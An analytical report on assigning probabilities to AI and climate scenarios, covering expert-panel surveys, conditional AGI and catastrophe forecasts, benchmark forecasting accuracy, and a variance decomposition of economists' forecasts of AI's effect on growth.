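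The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in 2020 that this presented a worst case as the most likely outcome. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that the pathway had closely matched cumulative emissions so far and was still useful for planning to mid-century. Both claims can be true because emissions pathways start close together and separate later. A pathway can fit the first 15 years well and still be unlikely to match emissions up to 2100.

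The label implied that the pathway was highly probable, without anyone having to defend a number. Even a rough published estimate could have shown users that they were studying an unlikely future, and they could still have had good reason to study it. Schneider wanted probabilities, but in *The worst-case scenario* he also asked what a world with 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide would look like.

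Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, researchers at the French business school EDHEC, have since tried to supply the missing probabilities. *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* starts with 5,905 estimates, from 207 studies, of the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists who estimate a higher cost generally recommend faster cuts in emissions, so the researchers could convert the spread of estimates into a spread of recommended policies. They then adjusted for governments doing less than economists recommend, and calculated the resulting temperatures.

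They also used a second method, *maximum entropy*, which spreads probability as evenly as the known constraints allow. In this case the constraints included which policies are technically and financially feasible. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), in *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, the journal version of the work, give these results for the end of the century:

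- The median warming is 2.8 to 2.9°C, slightly above the 2.7°C of the earlier version.
- The chance of more than 3°C is roughly 35–40%, as before.
- The chance of staying within 1.5°C is very low.
- The RCP8.5 pathway is unlikely, but not so unlikely that investors and regulators should leave it out of their stress tests.

Rebonato and colleagues report that the results hold up under different assumptions, but the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same limits on feasible policies and the same adjustment for what governments fail to do. The chance of passing 3°C is also sensitive to small changes. The median is just below 3°C, so moving the whole distribution up by 0.1 to 0.2°C would raise that chance to 50%. Still, an investor can see where the numbers came from and change an assumption, which is impossible with an unexplained phrase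 like "business as usual".

### The positions on AI

GO-Science puts the likelihood of its five AI scenarios outside the scope of its 2026 report. It argues that scenarios help with deep uncertainty, which more data or probability calculations cannot resolve. That is too strong, because new data can make some futures much less likely even though it can't settle what will happen in 2030. It has already done so for the OECD's stall scenario, read literally.

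Elsewhere in the report, the British team also writes that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030, and it expects the market for the most advanced systems to remain highly concentrated. That expectation seems to count against the Open Frontier scenario, in which models that anyone can download nearly match the best proprietary ones. A reader could infer a rough ranking of the scenarios from such remarks, but couldn't check it.

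The team couldn't assign weights to these five stories even if it wanted to publish them, because the stories overlap and their probabilities needn't sum to one. If AI progress is slow until 2028 and then takes off, both Slow Burn and Take-Off will be partly right. Treating the stories as equally likely has the same problem as it did in climate research, since Take-Off gets 20% if the five stories are weighted equally and 33% if the three capability trajectories are.

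The OECD originally planned to develop mutually exclusive AI scenarios, from a plateau to transformative advances, and to assess their relative likelihoods. Its expert group on AI futures discussed the plan at a meeting in March 2025. The OECD (2025) summary of the meeting records criticism of the scope, the definitions and the target year of 2035, but no objection to estimating likelihoods. In the paper that followed, Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities. They call all four classes plausible and say that the uncertainty makes it difficult to assign likelihoods.

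The paper does contain an informal ranking. Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what level of AI performance they expected in 2030, and the answers matched the two middle classes, slower progress and continued progress. All the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some experts included acceleration or even superintelligence by 2030, and some included a halt.

These answers don't show how unlikely the outer classes are. If every expert gave a stall 10%, slower progress 35%, continued progress 35% and acceleration 20%, nobody would name acceleration as the expected outcome, despite its 20% chance. "Plausible" here could mean a 20% chance or a 2% chance. The experts also gave their views before the measurements of early 2026, and they had little confidence in their predictions.

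Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as exact estimates to optimise around. They compare advanced AI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, events that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely they are. On this view, planners should choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle, especially ones nobody has prepared for.

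That is good advice about which plans to write, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on them. A ministry can write a contingency plan for almost anything, but it can't build stockpiles and hire staff for everything. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument for precaution, taken to extremes, can justify nearly any level of spending, and that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. A rough probability for each scenario helps to set a limit on spending.

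They also point out that forecasts can change what happens. A prediction that human-level AI will arrive soon may attract money and talent that bring it closer, as the semiconductor industry came to plan around Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate. This is a reason to publish AI forecasts carefully, including vivid scenarios without numbers, since investors and governments can react to those too.

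Some teams include probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, which has a three-year horizon, contains a chapter on drivers and probabilities, and the institute invites readers to comment on its estimates.

### Probabilities within a scenario

As a compromise, climate researchers describe policy choices in separate scenarios, without probabilities, and estimate the probabilities of other outcomes within each scenario. This avoids forecasting political decisions. Van Vuuren and Riahi observe that it is hard to say how likely strict climate policy is, but much easier to say what would probably follow if governments adopted it.

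Van Vuuren and colleagues tried this with the IPCC's four families of scenarios. For each storyline, they estimated a central value and a range for the most important uncertain factors. They then ran an energy-system model 500 times with values drawn from those ranges. In each family, 90% of the emissions results fell within about 40% of the central value. The results for three of the four families overlapped strongly, which showed that different stories about society could lead to similar emissions. Readers could not have seen this from the stories alone.

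The compromise puts no probability on whatever defines the scenarios, which may be the most important uncertainty. Van Vuuren and Riahi also present a study of the conditions for keeping warming below 2°C, in which delays in political action mattered more than uncertainty about climate physics, energy demand or technology. An analyst who puts no probability on political delay can't say how likely it is overall that the world will meet the 2°C target.

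Whether scenarios need probabilities depends on who is using the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious AI accident has a 4% chance if a government introduces strict safety rules and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A minister deciding on the rules needs to compare those two numbers, provided that the rules themselves cause the difference. It would be odd for the minister to forecast their own decision first. An insurer has no say in the decision and needs one number to set a price. If the insurer thinks there is a 30% chance of strict rules, the overall chance of an accident is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10%, or 8.2%. EDHEC's researchers wrote for investors and regulators, who mostly don't decide climate policy either, so it made sense to estimate what governments would do.

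A government often controls some of the things that affect an outcome and has to forecast others. British officials could estimate the chances of slower, continued and accelerating AI progress if Britain takes no new action, which is already the assumption behind the GO-Science scenarios. They would then compare the results under each of their own policies, without assigning probabilities to the policies themselves. But they don't decide what the United States and China do, so they would have to estimate the chance of an arms race as they would for any other uncertain event.

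## What do experts' probabilities for AI scenarios mean?

A forecaster who needs weights for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress can ask experts for them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate they are, has surveyed a large panel about AI since June 2025. Not all of the survey's percentages can go directly into the formulas at the start of this report, because some aren't probabilities and others hold only under a condition that is easy to miss.

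### The panel and its three classes

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations who receive a survey every month. About 60 superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public also answer surveys. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and explained their answers in writing. Individual experts disagreed widely, but as groups, computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy researchers gave similar forecasts.

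The institute described three classes of AI progress by the end of 2030. All three concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability generally counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that professional's salary.

In the slow class, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews at the level of a good doctoral student, handles about half the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can load a dishwasher in some homes, but it rarely solves difficult scientific problems. In the rapid class, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate class lies in between.

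In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues published average weights of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves about 49% for moderate progress. They used averages because each person's three answers add up to 100%, and so do the averages. Medians can add up to a different total. If three panelists each put 80% on a different scenario and 10% on each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, and the medians add up to only 30%.

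### Why a vote share isn't a probability

The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each class as the best match for the general level of AI progress, not how likely each class was. Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as chances and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world most like the rapid class. Readers soon objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate who expects 52% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning, but nobody could work out the 80% from the 52% alone.

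Let p be a panelist's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share they expect to choose it anyway if progress isn't. The vote share they should expect is

V = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 15% to say so if it doesn't. The expected vote share for rapid progress is then 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15%, or 21.5%, which is more than twice the panelist's own probability.

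Solving for p gives p = (V − b) / (a − b), so the probability implied by a 23% vote share depends on how well the panelist expects the panel to judge. The shares in the first two columns below are invented.

| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Choose "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress if V = 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
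| 70% | 0% | 33% |

The vote share equals the probability if the panelist expects everyone to judge correctly, or if the two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

A panelist's answer for "rapid" also differs from the chance that "rapid" gets the most votes. A panelist who is certain that the votes will split 40% slow, 35% moderate and 25% rapid should answer 25% for rapid, even though they think it has no chance of getting the most votes.

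The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Under squared error, the expected penalty for answering x is the variance of the vote share plus (x − V)², so a panelist does best by answering V, the mean. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, so the panelist above, who has a 90% chance of seeing a 15% vote share, should answer 15% instead of 21.5%. The institute uses squared error, but it seems unlikely that many panelists worked out the best answer during a long survey. One superforecaster who took part later said he had misread the question. The published 23% is therefore probably a mixture of expected vote shares and ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

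The institute asked about votes because it wants to score its panelists, and in 2030 people may still disagree about which class came true, but the votes can be counted. Its researchers also argued that the question separates a person's own opinion from their forecast of what other experts will conclude. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about how the others will vote. The researchers added that the wording had little effect on their main findings, which rested on many other questions.

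They accepted the objection to how they had described the result, though. By early December 2025 they had changed the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid class. This describes the answers accurately but doesn't give readers a probability for the rapid class. The survey could have asked how likely each class is and, separately, how the panel would vote, which the institute could score.

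In February 2026, Good Judgment disputed the summary of another of the panel's surveys, about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) is Good Judgment's complaint that the institute's summary had lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it runs a forecasting platform and recruits superforecasters from it.

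### Futures beyond the descriptions

The panel's three classes cover every possible future, because whatever happens by 2030 counts toward the class it matches best. The slow class therefore includes a future in which AI stopped improving in 2025, and the rapid class includes superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the AI that class describes.

This makes the weights exhaustive, but the descriptions then cover only part of each class. Critics thought the slow description was too ambitious for the bottom of the scale. One of the institute's researchers replied that some respondents thought the world had already reached the level it describes. Murphy and colleagues summarised slow progress as a plateau close to current levels. Part of the description may be out of date, given the 12-hour software tasks in the METR measurements mentioned earlier.

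The difference matters when someone multiplies a class's weight by a forecast that assumes AI matches the class's description. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the rapid class 23%. Of this, 15 points are for AI roughly as described, where the chance of some serious harm is 5%. The other 8 points are for AI far beyond the description, where the chance is 30%. The class then contributes 0.15 × 5% + 0.08 × 30%, or 3.15 percentage points, to the overall chance of harm. Multiplying the whole 23% by 5% gives only 1.15 points, which leaves out most of the risk.

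### When will AGI arrive, if it arrives?

In other questions, the institute does ask the panel for conditional probabilities. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

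The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median year for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, so this does not mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This is the probability of a majority, not an expected vote share, and its median among experts was 80%. Panelists then said when this would happen if it happened before 2100, and the 2050 median comes from those answers.

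Multiplying the two answers gives a rough unconditional forecast:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057, about seven years later than the conditional median.

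These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 20%, 40% and 30%, with a median of 30%. If the experts who are most confident of AGI also expect it soonest, the same expert gives the median answer to both questions, and multiplying the medians gives the exact result. That pattern seems natural, but we would need the individual answers to confirm it.

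The panel's forecast of when a smaller disaster will happen has a similar condition. In its next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. The unconditional chance by 2035 is therefore about 31%, with the same caveat about medians.

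### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The same survey asked about a much larger catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists estimated how likely AI was to cause this if progress up to 2030 was slow and if it was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these median forecasts from the experts:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio | Difference |
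|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The institute's headline was that rapid progress means a roughly fivefold increase in the probability of catastrophe. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The later ratios may be lower because the classes describe progress only up to 2030, and a world with slow progress until then could still build very powerful AI in the 2040s. However, the expected number of deaths depends on the gap in percentage points, which grows with time.

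A ratio of medians also may not reflect what a typical expert thinks. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 4% under slow progress, and at 5%, 2% and 8% respectively under rapid progress. The median rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%. But two of the three experts think rapid progress doubles the risk, and the other thinks it multiplies the risk by 50.

The institute avoided this problem when it calculated AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe, because it worked out each person's figure before taking the median. The median was about two-thirds in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. On either calculation, the gap is between two imagined worlds. Whether slowing AI down would remove it is a causal question, which a later section covers.

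Small probabilities can also depend heavily on how a survey asks for them. In a 2023 study by the institute, respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. This is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.08% and, say, 0.2%, though it is no reason to expect the same effect in an expert panel.

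### Have the weights changed since 2025?

The institute's summaries of its two surveys from spring 2026 contain no newer weights for the three classes. But the institute did repeat a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This suggests that some weight has moved towards faster progress, but panelists could expect AI to matter more by 2040 without changing their forecasts for 2030.

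The catastrophe forecasts provide another clue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) quotes the experts' chance of an AI catastrophe, with no scenario stated, as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These figures should be weighted averages of the chances in the three classes. Moderate progress is presumably at least as dangerous as slow progress. If one person held all these views, their weight r for rapid progress would therefore have to satisfy

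0.3% ≥ (1 − r) × 0.08% + r × 1%,

which means that r is at most 0.22 / 0.92, or about 24%. The 2050 figures give a maximum of 25%. The more dangerous moderate progress is, the lower the weight for rapid progress has to be.

Both limits are close to the 23% from November 2025, but this only weakly supports that figure, because no single person held all these views and the medians are probably rounded. If the 0.3% was rounded from a value between 0.25% and 0.35%, the limit for 2030 could be from 18% to 29%.

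### How accurate have expert panels been?

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2030 yet, and the conditional ones may never be scored. If progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will learn whether the panel's forecasts for slow or rapid progress were right. The available evidence of accuracy comes from shorter-term questions, mostly about *benchmarks*, which are standard tests of AI systems.

It includes an earlier tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar and the institute. In September 2025 the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

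LEAP's own experts made the same mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score on its hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

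A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The leading models had previously solved one each, but three between them, so the jump in what AI could do was smaller than it looks from the scores. Luck is still not a very good explanation, because a system with an independent 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more only about 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of several such systems would do so is higher, but forecasters should have allowed for that because the question was about the best score.

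Progress on longer software tasks also surprised the panel. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The year isn't over, but the forecast implied only about 18 more minutes of improvement in over seven months.

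Prominent public predictions have tended to fail in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five as settled. Only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard that year with 35 points out of 42. The other four predicted too much, for example that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its list doesn't show how accurate AI forecasters are in general.

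A result like the olympiad medal counts against a panel only to the extent that the panel thought it unlikely. For example, if one panel had given the medal a 5% chance and another had given it 50%, the result would be substantial evidence for preferring the second panel's view of AI and mathematics, because that panel thought it ten times as likely. But one question would not be enough to dismiss the first panel, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20.

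### Should a forecaster adjust the weights?

The benchmark errors are all in the same direction, which may justify moving weight from slow to rapid progress. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose a forecaster starts with 30% for slow, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid progress, and thinks that benchmark results as good as those up to mid-2026 had a 20%, 40% and 70% chance in those three cases. Multiplying each weight by its chance and rescaling the results to total 100% gives new weights of 15%, 50% and 35%. If the forecaster instead put the chances at 35%, 40% and 50%, because test scores are weak evidence of progress on novels, robots and cures for cancer, the new weights would be about 26%, 49% and 25%.

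The second calculation seems closer to what the evidence supports. The benchmarks mostly test mathematics, programming and answering questions, in which AI can improve without getting much better at physical work. Scores on them also tend to rise together, so the five surprises are not five independent pieces of evidence. A forecaster who starts from the panel's latest views also risks counting some results twice, because the panelists had already seen them. Some shift away from slow progress is justified, but there is no basis for a fixed correction such as doubling the weight for rapid progress, and even less for applying one to the 23%, which was not clearly a probability.

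The record doesn't show whether the catastrophe forecasts are too high or too low. Experts can underestimate how quickly AI learns to program and still overestimate how dangerous it will be. A forecaster who accepts the panel's conditional chances for 2050 but moves ten percentage points of weight from slow to rapid progress would raise their estimate of the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points. If the panel's 5% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress should be 1% or 20%, correcting it would matter much more.

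## Do experts disagree about AI progress or about its effects?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of more than 400. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 of them, ranging from the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 30 points in a model from the research group Epoch. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between such forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

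Two economists can reach different growth forecasts because they disagree about how AI will progress (the weights P(S)) or about what effects the same AI would have (the conditional forecasts P(H | S)). Knowing which is useful because better measurements of AI progress would do little to settle a dispute about how quickly companies adopt new technology.

### Cunningham's explanation

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, quote Cunningham's conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and less over its current economic impact, how quickly it will spread, and how well it can substitute for human work.

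Some forecasts of AI's economic effects seem to differ because they make different assumptions about AI progress. Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that firms would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He concluded that productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh considered a scenario in which AI can do every task within 20 years, and got growth of about 18% a year. A reader could accept both calculations, because they describe AI with different capabilities.

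But the list contains a counterexample. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's type of formula with their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his, without assuming that AI would do every task.

Published models are also an imperfect guide to what people disagree about. A model that assumes full automation gives a conditional forecast, and its author may not think the condition likely. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch model, has said he doesn't personally predict 30% growth over the next ten years. If every model assumes a different future, most of the differences between the results will come from the assumptions. A fairer test is to ask many people about the same futures.

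### The survey

Karger and colleagues did this in a survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom about 3% completed the survey. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They group the last two as "AI experts". The survey also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

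The economists who answered were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and continent. This made little difference to the results. Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, though. For example, economists with strong views on AI may have been more willing to spend a day answering questions about it.

The survey used the same slow, moderate and rapid classes of AI progress by 2030 as the LEAP panel. In the moderate class, AI can complete almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. The researchers reminded respondents that laws, social norms or technical problems could delay the use of such AI.

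On average, the economists put 38.6% on slow progress, 47.4% on moderate progress and 14.0% on rapid progress. Respondents judged which class a panel of experts would choose as the best match, so some of the earlier confusion between probabilities and vote shares may also affect these weights.

Respondents forecast each economic quantity four times, once unconditionally and once for each of the three classes. For some quantities, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the unconditional and rapid cases.

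Asking for both kinds of forecast let the researchers check whether each person's answers were consistent. The three weights have to sum to 100%, and the unconditional forecast has to fit the conditional ones. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in the three classes can't expect 5% overall. The researchers contacted people whose answers failed a check and let them revise. If someone made no changes, the researchers removed the forecasts that failed certain checks and kept the rest. The group results were much the same before and after these revisions and removals.

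### What the economists and AI experts expect

The table gives median forecasts for the United States. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. Growth had averaged 2.4% a year over the previous five years.

| | Economists, unconditional | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, unconditional | AI experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
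| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.3% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |

The economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet they expected growth barely above its recent average. The law of total probability has a counterpart for averages that shows how both can be true. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% under slow, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighting these gives

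0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%,

which matches their unconditional forecast, with the same caveat about medians as before. Even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would only raise the forecast to about 3.3%.

The economists' main reason was that new technology spreads slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

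The AI experts and the economists made the same unconditional growth forecast for the late 2020s. They differed most on growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, with the AI experts expecting 5.3% and the economists 3.5%. Their median estimates of the chance of rapid progress were closer, at 15% for the AI experts and 10% for the economists.

Individuals within each group differed much more. The middle half of the economists' probabilities ran from 16.8% to 60% for slow progress and from 6.7% to 20% for rapid progress. The middle half of their growth forecasts under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. So the economists disagree about both AI progress and its effects, and comparing the two disagreements requires a common unit.

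### Splitting the variance

The researchers used *variance*, the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the outcome. If Y is economic growth and S is the class of AI progress, the *law of total variance* is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

E means a weighted average across classes. E[Var(Y | S)] is how much growth varies within a class, on average. Var(E[Y | S]) is how much average growth varies between classes.

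The law follows from splitting the difference between an outcome and the overall mean into two parts: the outcome minus its class mean, and the class mean minus the overall mean. Squaring their sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within any class, the differences from the class mean average to zero, so the product also averages to zero and only the squares remain.

With many forecasters, imagine choosing one at random, drawing a class with that person's weights, and then drawing a growth rate from their forecast for that class. The growth rates vary partly because each forecaster is uncertain and partly because forecasters disagree. Writing I for the forecaster, both parts of the variance split again:

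E[Var(Y | S)] = E[Var(Y | S, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, I] | S)]

Var(E[Y | S]) = E[Var(E[Y | S] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | S] | I])

In the order of the formulas, the four components measure:

- how uncertain each forecaster is about growth within a class
- how much forecasters disagree about growth within the same class
- how uncertain each forecaster is about which class will occur
- how much forecasters disagree about the weights

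Experts who disagree about AI's effects forecast different growth rates for the same class, while those who disagree about AI progress assign different weights to the classes. To isolate the effect of the weights, the formula replaces each expert's growth rate for a class with the group's average.

Here is an invented example with two forecasters, Anna and Ben, and two classes.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
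| Chance of rapid progress | 30% | 10% |
| Expected growth if progress is rapid | 7% | 3% |
| Expected growth if it isn't | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation within either class | 1 point | 1 point |

The average chance of rapid progress is 20%. Anna supplies three-quarters of that probability, so her forecast counts for three-quarters of the group's average for the rapid class, which is 0.75 × 7% + 0.25 × 3% = 6%. The average for the other class is 2%. The calculation is then:

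- **Uncertainty within a class:** both forecasters have a standard deviation of 1, so this is 1² = 1.00.
- **Disagreement within a class:** they disagree only about the rapid class, where the variance between them is 0.75 × (7 − 6)² + 0.25 × (3 − 6)² = 3. Multiplying by the 20% weight gives 0.60.
- **Uncertainty about the class:** the class averages are 4 points apart, so a forecaster who gives rapid progress a chance p contributes p × (1 − p) × 4². This is 3.36 for Anna and 1.44 for Ben, with an average of 2.40.
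- **Disagreement about the weights:** with class averages of 6% and 2%, Anna's weights imply growth of 3.2% and Ben's imply 2.4%. Each is 0.4 from the midpoint, and 0.4² = 0.16.

More than half of the total variance of 4.16 comes from not knowing which class will occur. The disagreement about effects (0.60) is almost four times the disagreement about the weights (0.16).

Anna's overall forecast is 3.5% and Ben's is 2.1%, a gap of 1.4 points. If Ben adopted Anna's 30% chance of rapid progress, his forecast would rise by 0.2 points. If he adopted her 7% growth rate instead, it would rise by 0.4 points. Adopting both would close the gap, so more than half of it exists only because Anna is higher on both. The effects therefore don't explain four-fifths of the gap between their overall forecasts.

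### The result for economists

To apply this method, Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each economist's low, middle and high growth forecasts. Because they had asked for low and high values only in the unconditional and rapid cases, they merged slow and moderate progress into one class and worked out its mean and variance from the other answers. For growth in 2025–2029, they found:

| Source of variance | Share of the total |
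|---|---|
| An economist's own uncertainty within a class | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within the same class | 16.1% |
| An economist's own uncertainty about the class | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the weights | 0.3% |

Most of the variance therefore comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Nearly all of the variance that comes from disagreement concerns growth within the same class. The researchers conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that the economists disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

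The results for other questions were similar. Disagreement within classes accounted for 39.7% of the variance in economists' forecasts of participation in 2050, and disagreement about the weights accounted for 0.2%. Among the AI experts, the figures were 61.7% and 0.7%.

The 0.3% is so small because disagreement about the chance of rapid progress has little effect on growth forecasts. The study's figures imply that average growth is only about one percentage point higher in the rapid class than in the merged one, and that the chances economists give to rapid progress typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points. Together, these produce a typical difference of only about 0.08 points of growth, but economists' growth forecasts within the same class typically differ from the average by about 0.6 points.

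A comparison with the LEAP panel supports this. The panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the full survey. The two samples' economic forecasts hardly differed. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, this is expected, because a probability ten points higher should raise the growth forecast by only 0.1 points.

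### Does the method understate disagreement about AI?

The low average weight on rapid progress, 14%, doesn't explain why disagreement about effects contributes more variance than disagreement about the weights. It does limit how much the choice of class can matter, because two classes contribute most to the variance when each has a 50% chance. But suppose half of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it wouldn't happen, while their growth forecasts within each class varied as they do now. On the study's figures, disagreement about effects would still contribute more than twice as much variance as disagreement about the weights.

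Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, and merging the slow and moderate classes hides that disagreement. But their growth forecasts for those two classes differ by only 0.6 points. A rough calculation with three separate classes raises the contribution of the weights from 0.3% to about 2%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The researchers counted any growth rate above 10% as 10%, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. They acknowledge that some experts' forecasts were well above 10%. Removing the cap could strengthen their conclusion, even though the cap seems to hide strong disagreement about AI. Suppose 19 economists expect 3% growth under rapid progress and one expects 30%. The variance between them is about 2.3 if the 30% is counted as 10%, and about 35 if it is counted in full. Removing the cap also raises the average for the rapid class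 from 3.35% to 4.35%, which makes the weights matter more. But if growth in the other class averages 2.4%, a given disagreement about the weights contributes only about four times as much to the variance as before, while disagreement about effects in the rapid class contributes fifteen times as much.

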